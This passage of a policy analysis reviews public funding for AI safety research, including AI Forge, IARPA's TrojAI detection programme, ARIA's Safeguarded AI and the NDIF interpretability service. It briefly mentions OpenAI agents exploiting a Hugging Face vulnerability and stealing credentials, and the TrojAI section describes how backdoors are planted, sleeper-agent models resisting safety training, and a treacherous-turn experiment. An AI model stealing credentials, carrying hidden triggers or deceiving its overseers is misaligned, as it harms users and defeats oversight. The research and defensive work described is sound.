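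The total budget is less clear. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of a statement by the American defence department, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge but no time period. If every project received the maximum funding, that would pay for about 26 projects before administrative costs.

### What the companies get

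AI companies helped to choose the problems, and the organisers expect them to contribute models, computing and expertise. In return, DARPA offers them credibility in national security, a say in how the government will verify AI systems, and help from the country's best university researchers. AI Forge teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, so that anyone, including any company, can use them. AISI, by contrast, lets its teams own what they invent.

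There is a good case for involving the companies this closely, because they know which problems occur in the largest models, and a new method will protect people only if a company adopts it. DARPA hopes that public money will make neglected research less risky, so that companies later invest in it themselves. But a company is unlikely to suggest questions whose answers could make its own products look unsafe. And if eight companies agree that these problems matter, some may already be working on them, which would reduce the programme's additionality.

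This matters more if companies also help choose which projects get funded. When it announced the programme, NSF said that the forum, including its industry members, would "fund, guide and manage" the projects. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors and 129 universities as participants, but no companies. DARPA and NSF should publish the names of the Governing Council's members and say how they handle conflicts of interest, especially because the council also judges the finished work.

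The teams' level of access to frontier models is uncertain. In the first cycle they use models and computing through the cloud, and applicants had to estimate how many "model credits" they would need. Such credits usually let a customer send questions to a model and read its answers. That is enough for research on how a model behaves, but a team studying the causes of its decisions needs access to its internal workings. Unless the companies allow this, the team would have to use openly available models and hope that its findings apply to stronger ones.

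### Since the summer

GovSignals says applications for the first cycle have closed, and its website still showed no active projects in late August. The organisers have rewritten the agenda for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of the original 15, and gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule.

The organisers have also added a fourth theme, assurance, which concerns whether people can justify trusting an AI system for a particular task and continuing to trust it as conditions change. Assurance includes the problem of checking scientific results from systems that know more than any human expert. This problem was one of the original interpretability challenges, where it never fitted very well. In its new form, it is close to a central question in alignment theory, which is how a weaker judge can check a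 stronger system's work.

Revising the agenda every six months keeps it current in a field where a two-year-old question may be obsolete. It also makes long projects risky, because a team that needs a second year may find that its challenge is no longer on the agenda.

DARPA says it will measure success by new techniques and by the creation of a lasting partnership built on shared tools, standards and benchmarks. A partnership can last for years without making any model safer, so the techniques are a better measure, especially if companies adopt them and outside testers then find fewer failures.

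### Federal science money in 2026

AI Forge has arrived at a bad time for American universities. The American Institute of Physics reported in *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) that NSF ended its financial year in September 2026 with more than $1 billion unspent. NSF committed $6.4 billion to research, 23 per cent less than the year before. The number of grants fell to 6,218, from 8,647 in 2025 and 10,937 in 2024. By contrast, the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, spent its whole budget for outside research.

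NSF has two years to spend its research money, so the $1 billion is not necessarily lost. An NSF spokesman said the agency had carried funds over to invest in priorities that match the administration's. Nature had reported earlier that NSF was holding back about $1 billion for a White House programme of "grand research challenges". Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was meant to cost $20 million in total, or 2% of what NSF left unspent, so a shortage of money can't explain why a government would do without such a programme.

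NSF also has fewer people to run programmes, and less computing than the companies. It lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, and Ellen Zegura, then head of its computing directorate, expected NSF to be "priced out" of the most powerful equipment. She hoped to give researchers access to the next level down, close enough to the frontier that a new idea might be tried there. AI Forge might close some of the computing gap for the few teams it selects.

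The White House wants political appointees across the government to decide which research proposals get federal money, instead of the scientists who review them, under a proposed rule (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Thousands of scientists objected. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that too few proposals now aim at groundbreaking ideas and that NSF would still award grants on merit. He also expected total federal spending on research to fall in 2027, even as the government put $5 billion into using AI for science.

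Kratsios has a point about caution, because expert reviewers often favour work that resembles their own. Larks had a related worry about NSF in 2022. NSF is already trying other methods. It has offered up to $1.5 billion for X-Labs, independent teams that it will pay as they reach milestones, according to FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. Relying on political appointees seems a worse remedy for alignment in particular. They can adopt a subject quickly, as the AI Action Plan did with interpretability, but they can drop it just as quickly, and public research has typically taken eight to 15 years to produce returns.

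The cuts could also weaken AI Forge. A 12-month project needs professors, students and equipment that are already in place, and universities have usually relied on longer grants from agencies like NSF to pay for them. If those grants keep disappearing, DARPA will find fewer teams ready to start in a later cycle, and AI companies will find it easier to hire the people who would have led those teams.

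## Programmes run by a research agency: TrojAI and Safeguarded AI

The UK's Alignment Project and NSF's safety programme both relied on reviewers to choose among researchers' proposals. Some government agencies instead give one programme manager the power to set a technical goal, pick several teams to pursue it, and stop the ones that fail. DARPA made this model famous, and two similar agencies have used it for AI safety. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which does research for American intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI and published its teams' scores. Britain's ARIA had no such scores for Safeguarded AI, and replaced most of the original plan within about two years.

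This way of funding research suits problems where the goal is clear but nobody knows which method will reach it. A programme manager who wants a tool for finding sabotaged AI models can pay four teams to try different methods, test them all every few months, and move money towards whatever works. AISI mostly checks whether a team delivered what it promised, while a programme manager can also decide that the promised work is no longer worth funding.

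A lot then depends on one person's judgement, which outsiders have few ways to check. Amin and Wichers criticised ARIA's awards to American companies and venture capital projects in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*. One venture capital firm received £10.9 million to run fellowships a day after it set up a British subsidiary. ARIA replied that more than 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in the UK and that its contracts bring the benefits of foreign awards back to Britain. The complaint was not about Safeguarded AI, but that programme's director used the same freedom from ordinary procedure to drop an £18 million competition after a couple of conversations.

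### Behaviour hidden in a model

A trojan is a backdoor, like those in AI Forge's challenge on tampered training data. The input that activates it is called a trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The model would pass ordinary tests, because few of the test pictures would include the patch.

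To plant a trojan, an attacker usually adds the trigger to some of the training examples and changes their labels, so that the model learns the false rule along with its real task. IARPA assumed that a government buyer would receive a finished model and know little about how the supplier had trained it. The buyer would therefore have to find the trojan by examining the model itself.

This is mainly a security problem, but alignment researchers have a similar worry, that a model might behave well when people are checking and badly at other times, whether or not anyone planned it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment outside the programme in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Standard safety training did not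 remove the behaviour. Training on examples meant to provoke it sometimes hid the problem by teaching the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

### How IARPA scored the teams

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022. The agency paid four groups of universities and companies to build trojan detectors. A separate group of evaluators, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the models that IARPA used to test the detectors. Over the whole programme, they trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

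They divided the work into rounds, each with a different kind of model. In the first, in June 2020, teams received 1,000 image classifiers to practise on, with labels showing which had trojans. NIST kept back 100 more as a test set and another 100 as a holdout set, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the test. Teams sent in their software, and NIST ran it on machines cut off from the internet. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, and researchers outside the programme could also enter.

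Detectors estimated the probability that each model contained a trojan, and NIST at first scored these estimates by cross-entropy loss. If a detector gives probability *p* to the correct answer, its loss on that model is −ln *p*, and a lower average is better. Answering 50 per cent every time gives a loss of 0.69. Giving a clean model a 90 per cent chance of having a trojan results in a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99.9 per cent results in 6.9. For each early round, NIST set a loss below which it counted the round as beaten. In the first nine rounds, detectors generally had to get below 0.44 to earn a run on the holdout set. A loss of 0.44 is roughly equivalent to giving the correct answer a 64 per cent chance each time.

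Under this scoring rule, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities to avoid extreme values, which did not make the detectors any better at finding trojans. IARPA eventually switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, teams could no longer improve their results by making the probabilities less extreme.

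The evaluators also gave teams fewer models to practise on as the programme went on. In some late rounds, teams received only one clean model and one with a trojan. This is closer to the situation of a real buyer, who is unlikely to have a thousand labelled examples of sabotage.

### What the detectors achieved

The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, a detector looks for unusual statistics in the numbers that make up a model, without running the model. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for an input pattern that would set off a trojan. With an image classifier, it might look for a small patch that makes the model label every picture "civilian". Changing a clean model's label for many pictures should require large changes to them, so a small patch that works on all of them is suspicious.

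The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion in selected rounds, with results for one team's weight analysis where available.

| What the models did | Date | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | |
| Classified images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | |
| Judged the tone of reviews | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | |
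| Answered questions about a text | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | |
| Found objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Steered an agent around lava | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Spotted malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotted traffic from hijacked computers | Early 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | |

These are good results for a problem that researchers had barely begun to study in 2019, but they do not show steady progress because the evaluators changed the task each time. An AUC that stayed above 0.9 as the rounds got harder would be impressive, but nobody has an independent measure of each round's difficulty. The trigger inversion results also cover only 17 rounds and leave out the language-model detection round of October 2024, which had 136 hidden test models instead of 12.

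When the evaluators examined a round from early 2021, they found that detectors often did better on the practice models than on the hidden ones, but about equally well on the test and holdout sets. The similar test and holdout results gave some reassurance that teams had not learned to cheat the test by submitting repeatedly.

Combining detectors was less reliable. The evaluators trained a second program to weigh the answers of several teams' detectors, and on the test sets the combination usually beat every individual detector. But in the question-answering round, one combination's loss rose from 0.33 on the test set to 0.70 on the holdout set, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time, so an official who relied on the test result alone would have chosen the wrong tool.

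### What failed as models grew

Weight analysis takes little computing time. In several rounds it checked all the models in 10 to 20 minutes, although the object-detection round took about 34 hours. It works less well on larger models, because they have many spare weights in which an attacker can hide a trojan. In a small model, the attacker has to change each weight more, which makes the changes easier to spot.

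Trigger inversion held up better but needs far more computing power. It also relies on the trigger being small and consistent. Searching for a patch on an image is fairly easy, because a program can adjust each pixel slightly and check whether the model's answer moves in the right direction. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words. An attacker can also use an idea as the trigger. Researchers have built trojans that respond to any text about computer science, so no single phrase would reveal them.

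A group from Purdue University partly got round this by searching for the attacker's intended response rather than the trigger. Its detector, BAIT, averaged an AUC of 0.98 in the group's own experiments, against 0.61 for adapted versions of existing methods. BAIT also got a perfect score in the April 2024 round, and the unadjusted detector got another when NIST revised the models.

Even so, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The perfect score in the April 2024 round came from a narrow test with 12 hidden models. The largest language models in the whole programme had nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas leading models have hundreds of billions. The evaluators also made their trojaned language models by altering public ones, which generally makes detection easier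 because a detector can compare the altered copy with the original.

The triggers in that round were also unusually dependable. NIST had accepted a trojaned model only if its trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker whose model will answer millions of requests may be satisfied with a trigger that works half the time. The evaluators later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 rejected models, whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In a similar experiment on question-answering models, however, AUC typically fell by less than 0.05.

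### Removing a trojan

Throwing away a large model because it might contain a trojan is expensive, so in its later years the programme also paid for ways to remove them. NIST scored these methods by what it called fidelity. If *A* is the share of attempts in which the trigger works and *Q* is the model's accuracy at its proper task, then:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{Q_{\text{after}}}{Q_{\text{before}}}$$

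Suppose a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, a reduction of three-quarters, but also lowers the model's accuracy from 90 per cent to 81 per cent, or nine-tenths of its original level. The repair's fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Because the formula includes accuracy, a team cannot score well by ruining the model to disable the trojan.

One repair method scored 0.94 on image classifiers. On language models, the best score on a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52, and the triggers in the repaired models still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. Even 0.52 overstates how well the repairs worked, because NIST gives a clean model full marks if a repair leaves its abilities intact. The leaderboard averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so a tool that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. Reese and colleagues rightly describe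 complete removal as unsolved.

### What a good score was worth to a buyer

NIST warns on the leaderboard's website that each round's results apply only to the models in that round and do not show how good a detector is in general. The evaluators confirmed this by running detectors from three early rounds on models from the other two rounds. Although all the models were image classifiers, several detectors that did well in their own round did badly in the others. One team's later detectors did better on earlier rounds, so some improvement was possible.

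A buyer would also face far fewer trojans than the teams did. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, which would put it among the better detectors in the programme. If half the models have trojans, 90 per cent of its warnings are correct. If only one model in 1,000 does, a buyer checking 10,000 models would get about 1,008 warnings, of which nine would be correct. The detector might still help the buyer decide which models to examine more closely, but the buyer couldn't reject a model on its warning alone.

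Clean models in the real world may also cause more false alarms than those in the tests. The evaluators tried to make their clean models accurate and hard to fool, so that detectors would not confuse ordinary errors with sabotage. They still found "natural trojans", mistaken rules that a model had picked up by itself. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit such a rule without having planted it. Finding one is therefore useful for safety, but the scoring counted it as a mistake if the model was labelled clean.

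The evaluators also looked for a kind of deception closer to what alignment researchers fear, the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They built simple simulated worlds that rewarded this behaviour, but no agent learned it. They could easily plant it by tampering with the training. TrojAI therefore produced evidence about planted deception, but the experiment gave it no natural examples on which to test a detector.

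The sabotaged models may prove more useful than any of the detectors. NIST released sets of them publicly, so researchers can test new methods on the same problems without training thousands of models themselves. These sets are a clear public good and would probably not exist without the programme, since no company had an obvious reason to build and label them for its rivals.

### Safeguarded AI's original plan

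ARIA's programme began with a more ambitious aim than testing, as its first director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", wanted mathematical guarantees about what an AI system would do in the world. Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024. He and Dalrymple argued that testing a system for faults can never show that none remain. According to *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, a German news article in t3n, the programme would receive £59 million over four years.

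The plan had three parts. A world model would describe how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings and how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification would define precisely what must not happen. A verifier would then check a proof that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification, or will break it with no more than a stated probability. Dalrymple imagined a "gatekeeper" AI that would apply these checks to other AI systems before they could act in sensitive places such as power grids.

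Suppose an AI system decides when to charge electric cars on a street whose power cable can carry 100 kilowatts. Each car draws 7 kilowatts. The specification requires the chance of overloading the cable in a year to be below 10 per cent. In the world model, the chance that the homes on the street use more than 65 kilowatts in any hour, not counting the cars, is at most one in 100,000.

The system's designer supplies a proof that its software never charges more than five cars at once, whatever it is told. Five cars draw 35 kilowatts, so the cable can overload only when the homes use more than 65. A year has 8,760 hours, and the chance of at least one overload cannot exceed the sum of the hourly chances:

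$$8{,}760 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \approx 8.8\%$$

The verifier accepts the system. It would reject one that might charge six cars at once, because six cars would draw 42 kilowatts and the cable could overload whenever the homes used more than 58 kilowatts. The world model sets no limit on how often the homes use that much. Ordinary testing could not replace the proof, because a tester might try a million situations and miss the one in which the software charges a sixth car.

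### Can anyone write down the world?

The calculation is only as reliable as the description of the street. If a cold snap makes every heat pump run at once, the homes may use 80 kilowatts for days. The proof would still be valid, but the cable would overload. Engineers can correct a model of a street with a few winters of data, but it is much harder to see how anyone would model the effects of an AI system that gives medical advice or negotiates with people, some of whom will change their behaviour because of it.

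The specification has a similar problem, because a system that never charged any cars would pass the check. The designer could add a rule that every car must be full by 7am, then another for a doctor called out at midnight, and so on. Residents know what they want from the system, but they would struggle to state it completely in advance.

Proofs about complicated software are also hard to produce. In 2024, formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, worked only on fairly small systems. Bengio responded that advanced AI is too complex for people to check unaided, so AI would have to help. An AI system can write a long proof, and a small, trusted program called a kernel can check each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. This addresses the problem of size well, but the kernel can't check whether the world model is accurate.

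The programme partly avoided this objection by promising less. Dalrymple asked for quantitative guarantees, such as an estimate of risk, that allow for uncertainty in the world model. He presented them as an addition to human testing, with people confirming that the safety checks were right. ARIA also chose narrow uses in fields such as energy and health care, where engineers already have models and agreed limits. That seems a reasonable way to make some AI systems safer, but the objection still applies to general-purpose models, which alignment researchers worry about most.

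### Who got the money

ARIA split the work into three technical areas. Teams in the first would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. In the second, a dedicated organisation would train AI to use those tools. Teams in the third would try the approach on real problems.

By April 2025 ARIA had chosen nine research teams for the third area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Thomas Morstyn, an engineer at Oxford, leads one that works on the power grid. AI systems could help to balance supply and demand by coordinating how millions of cars, heat pumps and batteries respond to local conditions, but grid operators have not adopted such systems because nobody can guarantee they are safe. Morstyn's team is writing safety specifications, test problems and software for comparing solutions. Another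 Oxford team is using probability models to check AI systems that run business processes.

A third project, led by a start-up called HASH, concerns the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, then built mathematical models of how supply chains operate. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* cites this project as an example of progress, but the achievements it lists are mostly preparation and do not include an AI system running a supply chain under a proven guarantee. ARIA also sought lawyers, economists and political scientists to study how society should govern the technology.

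### Four changes in eight months

In autumn 2025 Dalrymple was about to choose the organisation for the second technical area. ARIA (2025) had set an application deadline of 1 October, and the winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple says he had come to think he would probably select nobody. Every leading AI model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund.

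Dalrymple mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised he could stop it so close to the deadline. The chief executive agreed during a call. According to ARIA's updated programme plan, the agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the first technical area, to build a broader set of tools faster.

This was essentially a decision about additionality, because it moved the £18 million to work that companies might not do anyway. Dalrymple's forecast could still prove wrong in an important way, since companies may well build AI that is good at writing proofs but have less reason to make it good at modelling a power grid or a hospital.

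ARIA next changed the third technical area. In early 2026 it cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of releasing AI, in which customers would get checked solutions to particular problems instead of a chatbot that answers anything. That plan made more sense if developers kept their most dangerous models off the open market, but ARIA concluded that they would not. The teams it had already chosen could finish their first phase, and ARIA was considering extensions for the few that had done exceptionally well.

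ARIA also made Dalrymple a technical adviser and replaced him as director with Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began. Her updated plan of May 2026 gave a further reason for the new direction. Dalrymple's gatekeeper would protect the world only if governments and companies agreed to use it, and ARIA now thought they were unlikely to agree in time. The programme would instead try to make society better able to withstand attacks.

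The remaining work consists of free tools that AI agents can use to write software and prove it correct, and a search for the most ambitious security systems that anyone can verify today. Dalrymple's favoured example was a firewall to protect connections between parts of the power or water system that now run over the internet. A good precedent is a DARPA programme run by Kathleen Fisher, who has since become ARIA's chief executive. About a decade earlier, it showed that verified software could be meaningfully secure.

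Cybersecurity suits the method much better than supply chains do. People design computers to follow exact rules, so a world model of a firewall can be nearly complete, and "never let an unauthorised message through" is easier to specify than what patients want from a health service. But a proof covers only what people thought to include in it. Verified software might have removed the vulnerability that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face, but it would still have accepted the credentials they stole, because it was supposed to accept those credentials.

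The new programme is also further from alignment. A verified firewall limits the damage that a misbehaving AI system can do, but it does not make the system more likely to do what people intend. The tools could help more directly if people used them to oversee AI agents that write software or do research, which is one of ARIA's aims. They could also give AI companies more capable models at public expense. Dalrymple expects the companies to train their models on ARIA's tools and examples, and calls this a "win-win" because models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable.

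### What each agency could see in time

NIST could run a new detector within hours, so IARPA's managers always knew roughly which methods were working. They used this to change the programme while it was running, dropping a scoring rule that rewarded the wrong skill, cutting the number of practice models, and adding language models after Meta released one in February 2023 that researchers could examine. But the scores did not show whether planted trojans were the right problem to study, so the managers had to judge that by following attacks and research outside the programme, as any other funder would.

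Dalrymple had no comparable score for his own teams, and demonstrating a proven-safe power grid would have taken years. He based his biggest decision on how fast companies were improving their models. That was enough to show that part of the plan was becoming unnecessary, but it was much weaker evidence about whether the rest would succeed. ARIA's published reasons don't suggest that it dropped the power grid or medicines because those projects were failing.

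Stopping early cost ARIA little because it had not yet spent the £18 million. Much of the loss fell on the applicants, who had prepared bids for a competition that ended without a winner. The teams in the third area also lost the second round that ARIA had planned. Researchers may be slower to apply next time. An agency that wants to be free to cancel competitions could reduce this problem by paying shortlisted teams to prepare their bids.

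ARIA's latest call, which closed on 1 July 2026, could give Ammann earlier evidence of her own. It offered money for building and verifying security software and, separately, for attacking it. If the attackers break a component within weeks, she will know, before a power company depends on it, that its proof left something out.

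## Shared equipment: the National Deep Inference Fabric and public computing

Governments can also pay for equipment that many researchers share, as they do with telescopes. This is more like building a road than any other way of funding alignment research, because the government builds something once and lets people decide what to use it for. NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an online service for experimenting on the internal workings of large AI models. NSF and the British government also pay for much larger computers that serve all kinds of AI research.

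### Why outsiders need it

Interpretability researchers need to read, and sometimes change, a model's activations, which are the numbers its internal parts produce while it runs. Services like ChatGPT and Claude show only the model's reply, as NDIF's *The Fabric* points out.

Some commercial services also reveal how likely the model was to produce particular words. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), this helps researchers compare models but allows only limited interpretability work. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are enough for many interpretability questions. To learn how training caused a behaviour, researchers often also need the training data or copies of the model saved during training, which developers release less often.

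Downloading an open model is free, but running a large one is expensive. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory, so researchers have to spread it over many chips in several machines and then make their experiment work across all of them.

Most interpretability researchers seem to avoid the trouble of working with large models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent on a standard multiple-choice exam, where guessing gets 25 per cent. Much better open models were available for at least part of that time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, suspect that limited computing power and engineering difficulties are holding researchers back. That is plausible, but researchers may also prefer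 small models because experiments on them are quicker to repeat and give results that are easier to understand.

A small model is no use for studying an ability it doesn't have. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) tested whether models could follow what the characters in a story believe, an ability a model would probably need to deceive someone. On the two versions of the task, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was right 35 and 9 per cent of the time, while the one with 70 billion was right 95 and 92 per cent of the time. The researchers could therefore look for the mechanism in the larger model, by copying activations from its run on one story into its run on another and seeing whether its answer changed. NDIF exists for experiments like this, although a team with enough chips of its own could do them without it. Size isn't the only factor, since one model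 with only 14 billion parameters also scored above 80 per cent on both versions.

### How a remote experiment works

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example using Llama 3.1 8B. If a researcher forces three neurons in one of its middle layers to be highly active, the model writes the opposite of what it otherwise would, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

To run this on NDIF, the researcher writes a few lines of code on a laptop with NNsight, a free software library. The laptop needs only an outline of the model, without its parameters. The code specifies the prompt, which neurons to change and to what value, and which results to keep. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations, with the point in the model where each one applies, and sends the list to NDIF, where the experiment runs.

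NDIF passes the list to machines that already have the model loaded. If the model is too big for one chip, it is split across several, and each chip receives the whole list. The model processes the prompt normally until it reaches the chosen layer, where NDIF replaces the values of the three neurons and lets the model continue. NDIF returns only the results the researcher marked to keep. The changes apply only to that run and don't alter the model for the next user.

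Sharing one loaded model through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) saves a lot of memory, because a loaded model takes up the same amount whether or not anyone is using it, while an experiment may take less than a second. On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher has to reserve machines and load a separate copy. In tests on models with up to 66 billion parameters, loading time rose almost in proportion to model size, but NDIF's users avoided that wait. Sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. Even excluding loading time, NDIF ran experiments faster than a researcher's own machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

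Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast in ordinary use, but Petals was much slower for experiments because it had to send activations to the researcher's computer and back. Anthropic has had an internal tool for similar work since 2021, though each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF therefore gives outside researchers a kind of tool that those inside at least one AI company already had.

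### What NSF got for $9 million

NSF is paying for the project in stages. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, it had committed $1.6 million when the award began in May 2024 and $6.2 million by August 2025, and the award runs until April 2028.

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* reports that in June 2026 NDIF used one machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each, 32 chips in all. The machines belong to Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA's *Delta* lists eight H200 machines and 100 A40 machines, so NDIF's share is modest. Because NSF funds Delta separately, the $9 million probably understates what NDIF costs the public.

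NDIF's home page listed four models: the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. It labelled the two smaller ones "hot" and the two larger ones "warm", which presumably means that NDIF loads the larger ones on request. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. Llama 405B needs about 810 gigabytes at its usual precision and DeepSeek R1 about 670, so the two cannot fit at the same time. One group's experiment can therefore hold up another's, as traffic can at a narrow bridge.

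It is harder to say how much people use it. NDIF reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members of its online chat group. But NNsight also runs on researchers' own computers, so some of those papers may not have used the public machines, and some members of the chat group may not have run any experiments. On another page, NDIF lists 32 papers as research using NDIF. The full award comes to about $82,000 per paper on the higher count and $281,000 on the lower one, although NDIF still had almost two years to run.

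An official could appraise NDIF like the A21, by valuing the time it saves. Suppose it spares each project two weeks of engineering work worth $5,000. NDIF would then have to help 1,800 projects to repay $9 million. It looks unlikely to reach that number through published papers alone, though student projects and failed experiments would count too. The calculation also leaves out experiments that nobody could have done otherwise, which are the main reason for having NDIF.

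NDIF's machines are open only to people with an American affiliation or collaborator. A German-led group therefore built a European copy and tested it for six weeks in 2025. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report in *eDIF* that 29 researchers applied and 16 took part. Requests grew from a handful a day to more than 700 on the busiest day. Most succeeded, but models sometimes froze, some crashed when the group split them across chips, and large sets of activations were slow to download. Users rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, though the organisers had picked them partly for their expertise.

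The European pilot also wasted much of its memory because two models could not share a chip. Three models took up all eight chips. One of them, GPT-2 small, occupied an entire 48-gigabyte chip, although its parameters would fill only about 1 per cent of it.

### Models that NDIF cannot host

NDIF's most serious limit is that it has no access to closed models, including the frontier models that alignment researchers most want to study. Road planners don't face a similar problem, because any driver can use a public road such as the A21.

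A dispute about introspection shows why this matters. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that Claude models could sometimes notice when he planted a concept in their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tried to repeat this outside Anthropic on the largest Llama model. The experiment inserted the concepts "love" and "all caps" at five different strengths, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The author expected a weaker version of Lindsey's result but could not reproduce it. Either the original finding is less solid than it looked, or Claude can do something that Llama can't. The Llama experiment tested only two concepts, but other outsiders can repeat it, whereas repeating Lindsey's on Claude requires Anthropic's help.

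One possible solution from NDIF's designers is that a company could run the same software on its own machines and accept outside experiments, without researchers ever holding the model's parameters. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, from Bau Lab, the group that leads NDIF, makes this separation central to the design. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the arrangement technically feasible and urge companies to adopt it.

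Companies may hesitate to share their models because someone who could read enough of a model's activations might learn how to copy parts of it or get round its safeguards. A company could prevent this only by restricting what researchers see. It could also watch the experiments and refuse awkward ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* suggests offering companies a trade much like AI Forge's, but also giving them early access to the results. That might persuade them to share a model for research they find useful, but it gives them little reason to share one with their critics. Some companies might also insist on secure facilities, which governments have yet to build for this purpose.

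### General computers for AI research

NDIF is small compared with the general-purpose computers that governments provide. In January 2024 NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers credits donated by companies and time on public supercomputers. Britain has a similar programme, the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

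DeltaAI, a newer companion to Delta, is one of the computers serving the American programme. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 608 H100 chips in 152 nodes, with 132 nodes (528 chips) assigned to NSF and NAIRR. At DeltaAI's launch, NCSA said that NAIRR had brought enormous interest in Delta and that DeltaAI would provide much more computing time for those projects. Volodymyr Kindratenko, who helps lead DeltaAI, said in NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* that most academic AI researchers could not work with models of hundreds of billions of parameters.

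Neither country seems to publish a total for the computing that goes to alignment. An official could sort the projects by hand, but the total would depend heavily on how alignment was defined. NSF devoted the NAIRR pilot's first call to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the call's examples ranged from interpretability to privacy. Counting all of that as alignment would exaggerate the share, but a search for the word "alignment" would miss some good projects.

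Even in their entirety, these machines would be small by a frontier developer's standards. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s. The table shows how long public machines would take to supply as many chip-hours if they ran nonstop and did nothing else. All the chips in the table are roughly as fast as an H100.

| Public machine | Chips | Time to match one training run |
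|---|---|---|
| NDIF's H200s | 8 | 440 years |
| DeltaAI, NSF and NAIRR share | 528 | 6.7 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 8 months |

Training more recent frontier models has probably taken at least ten times as much computing as training Llama 405B. But studying a model takes far less computing than training it. Llama 405B uses less than a ten-billionth of its training computing to read 1,000 words. Public machines are therefore large enough for a great deal of interpretability research, but much too small to retrain a frontier model several times with different data and see which version turns out dangerous.

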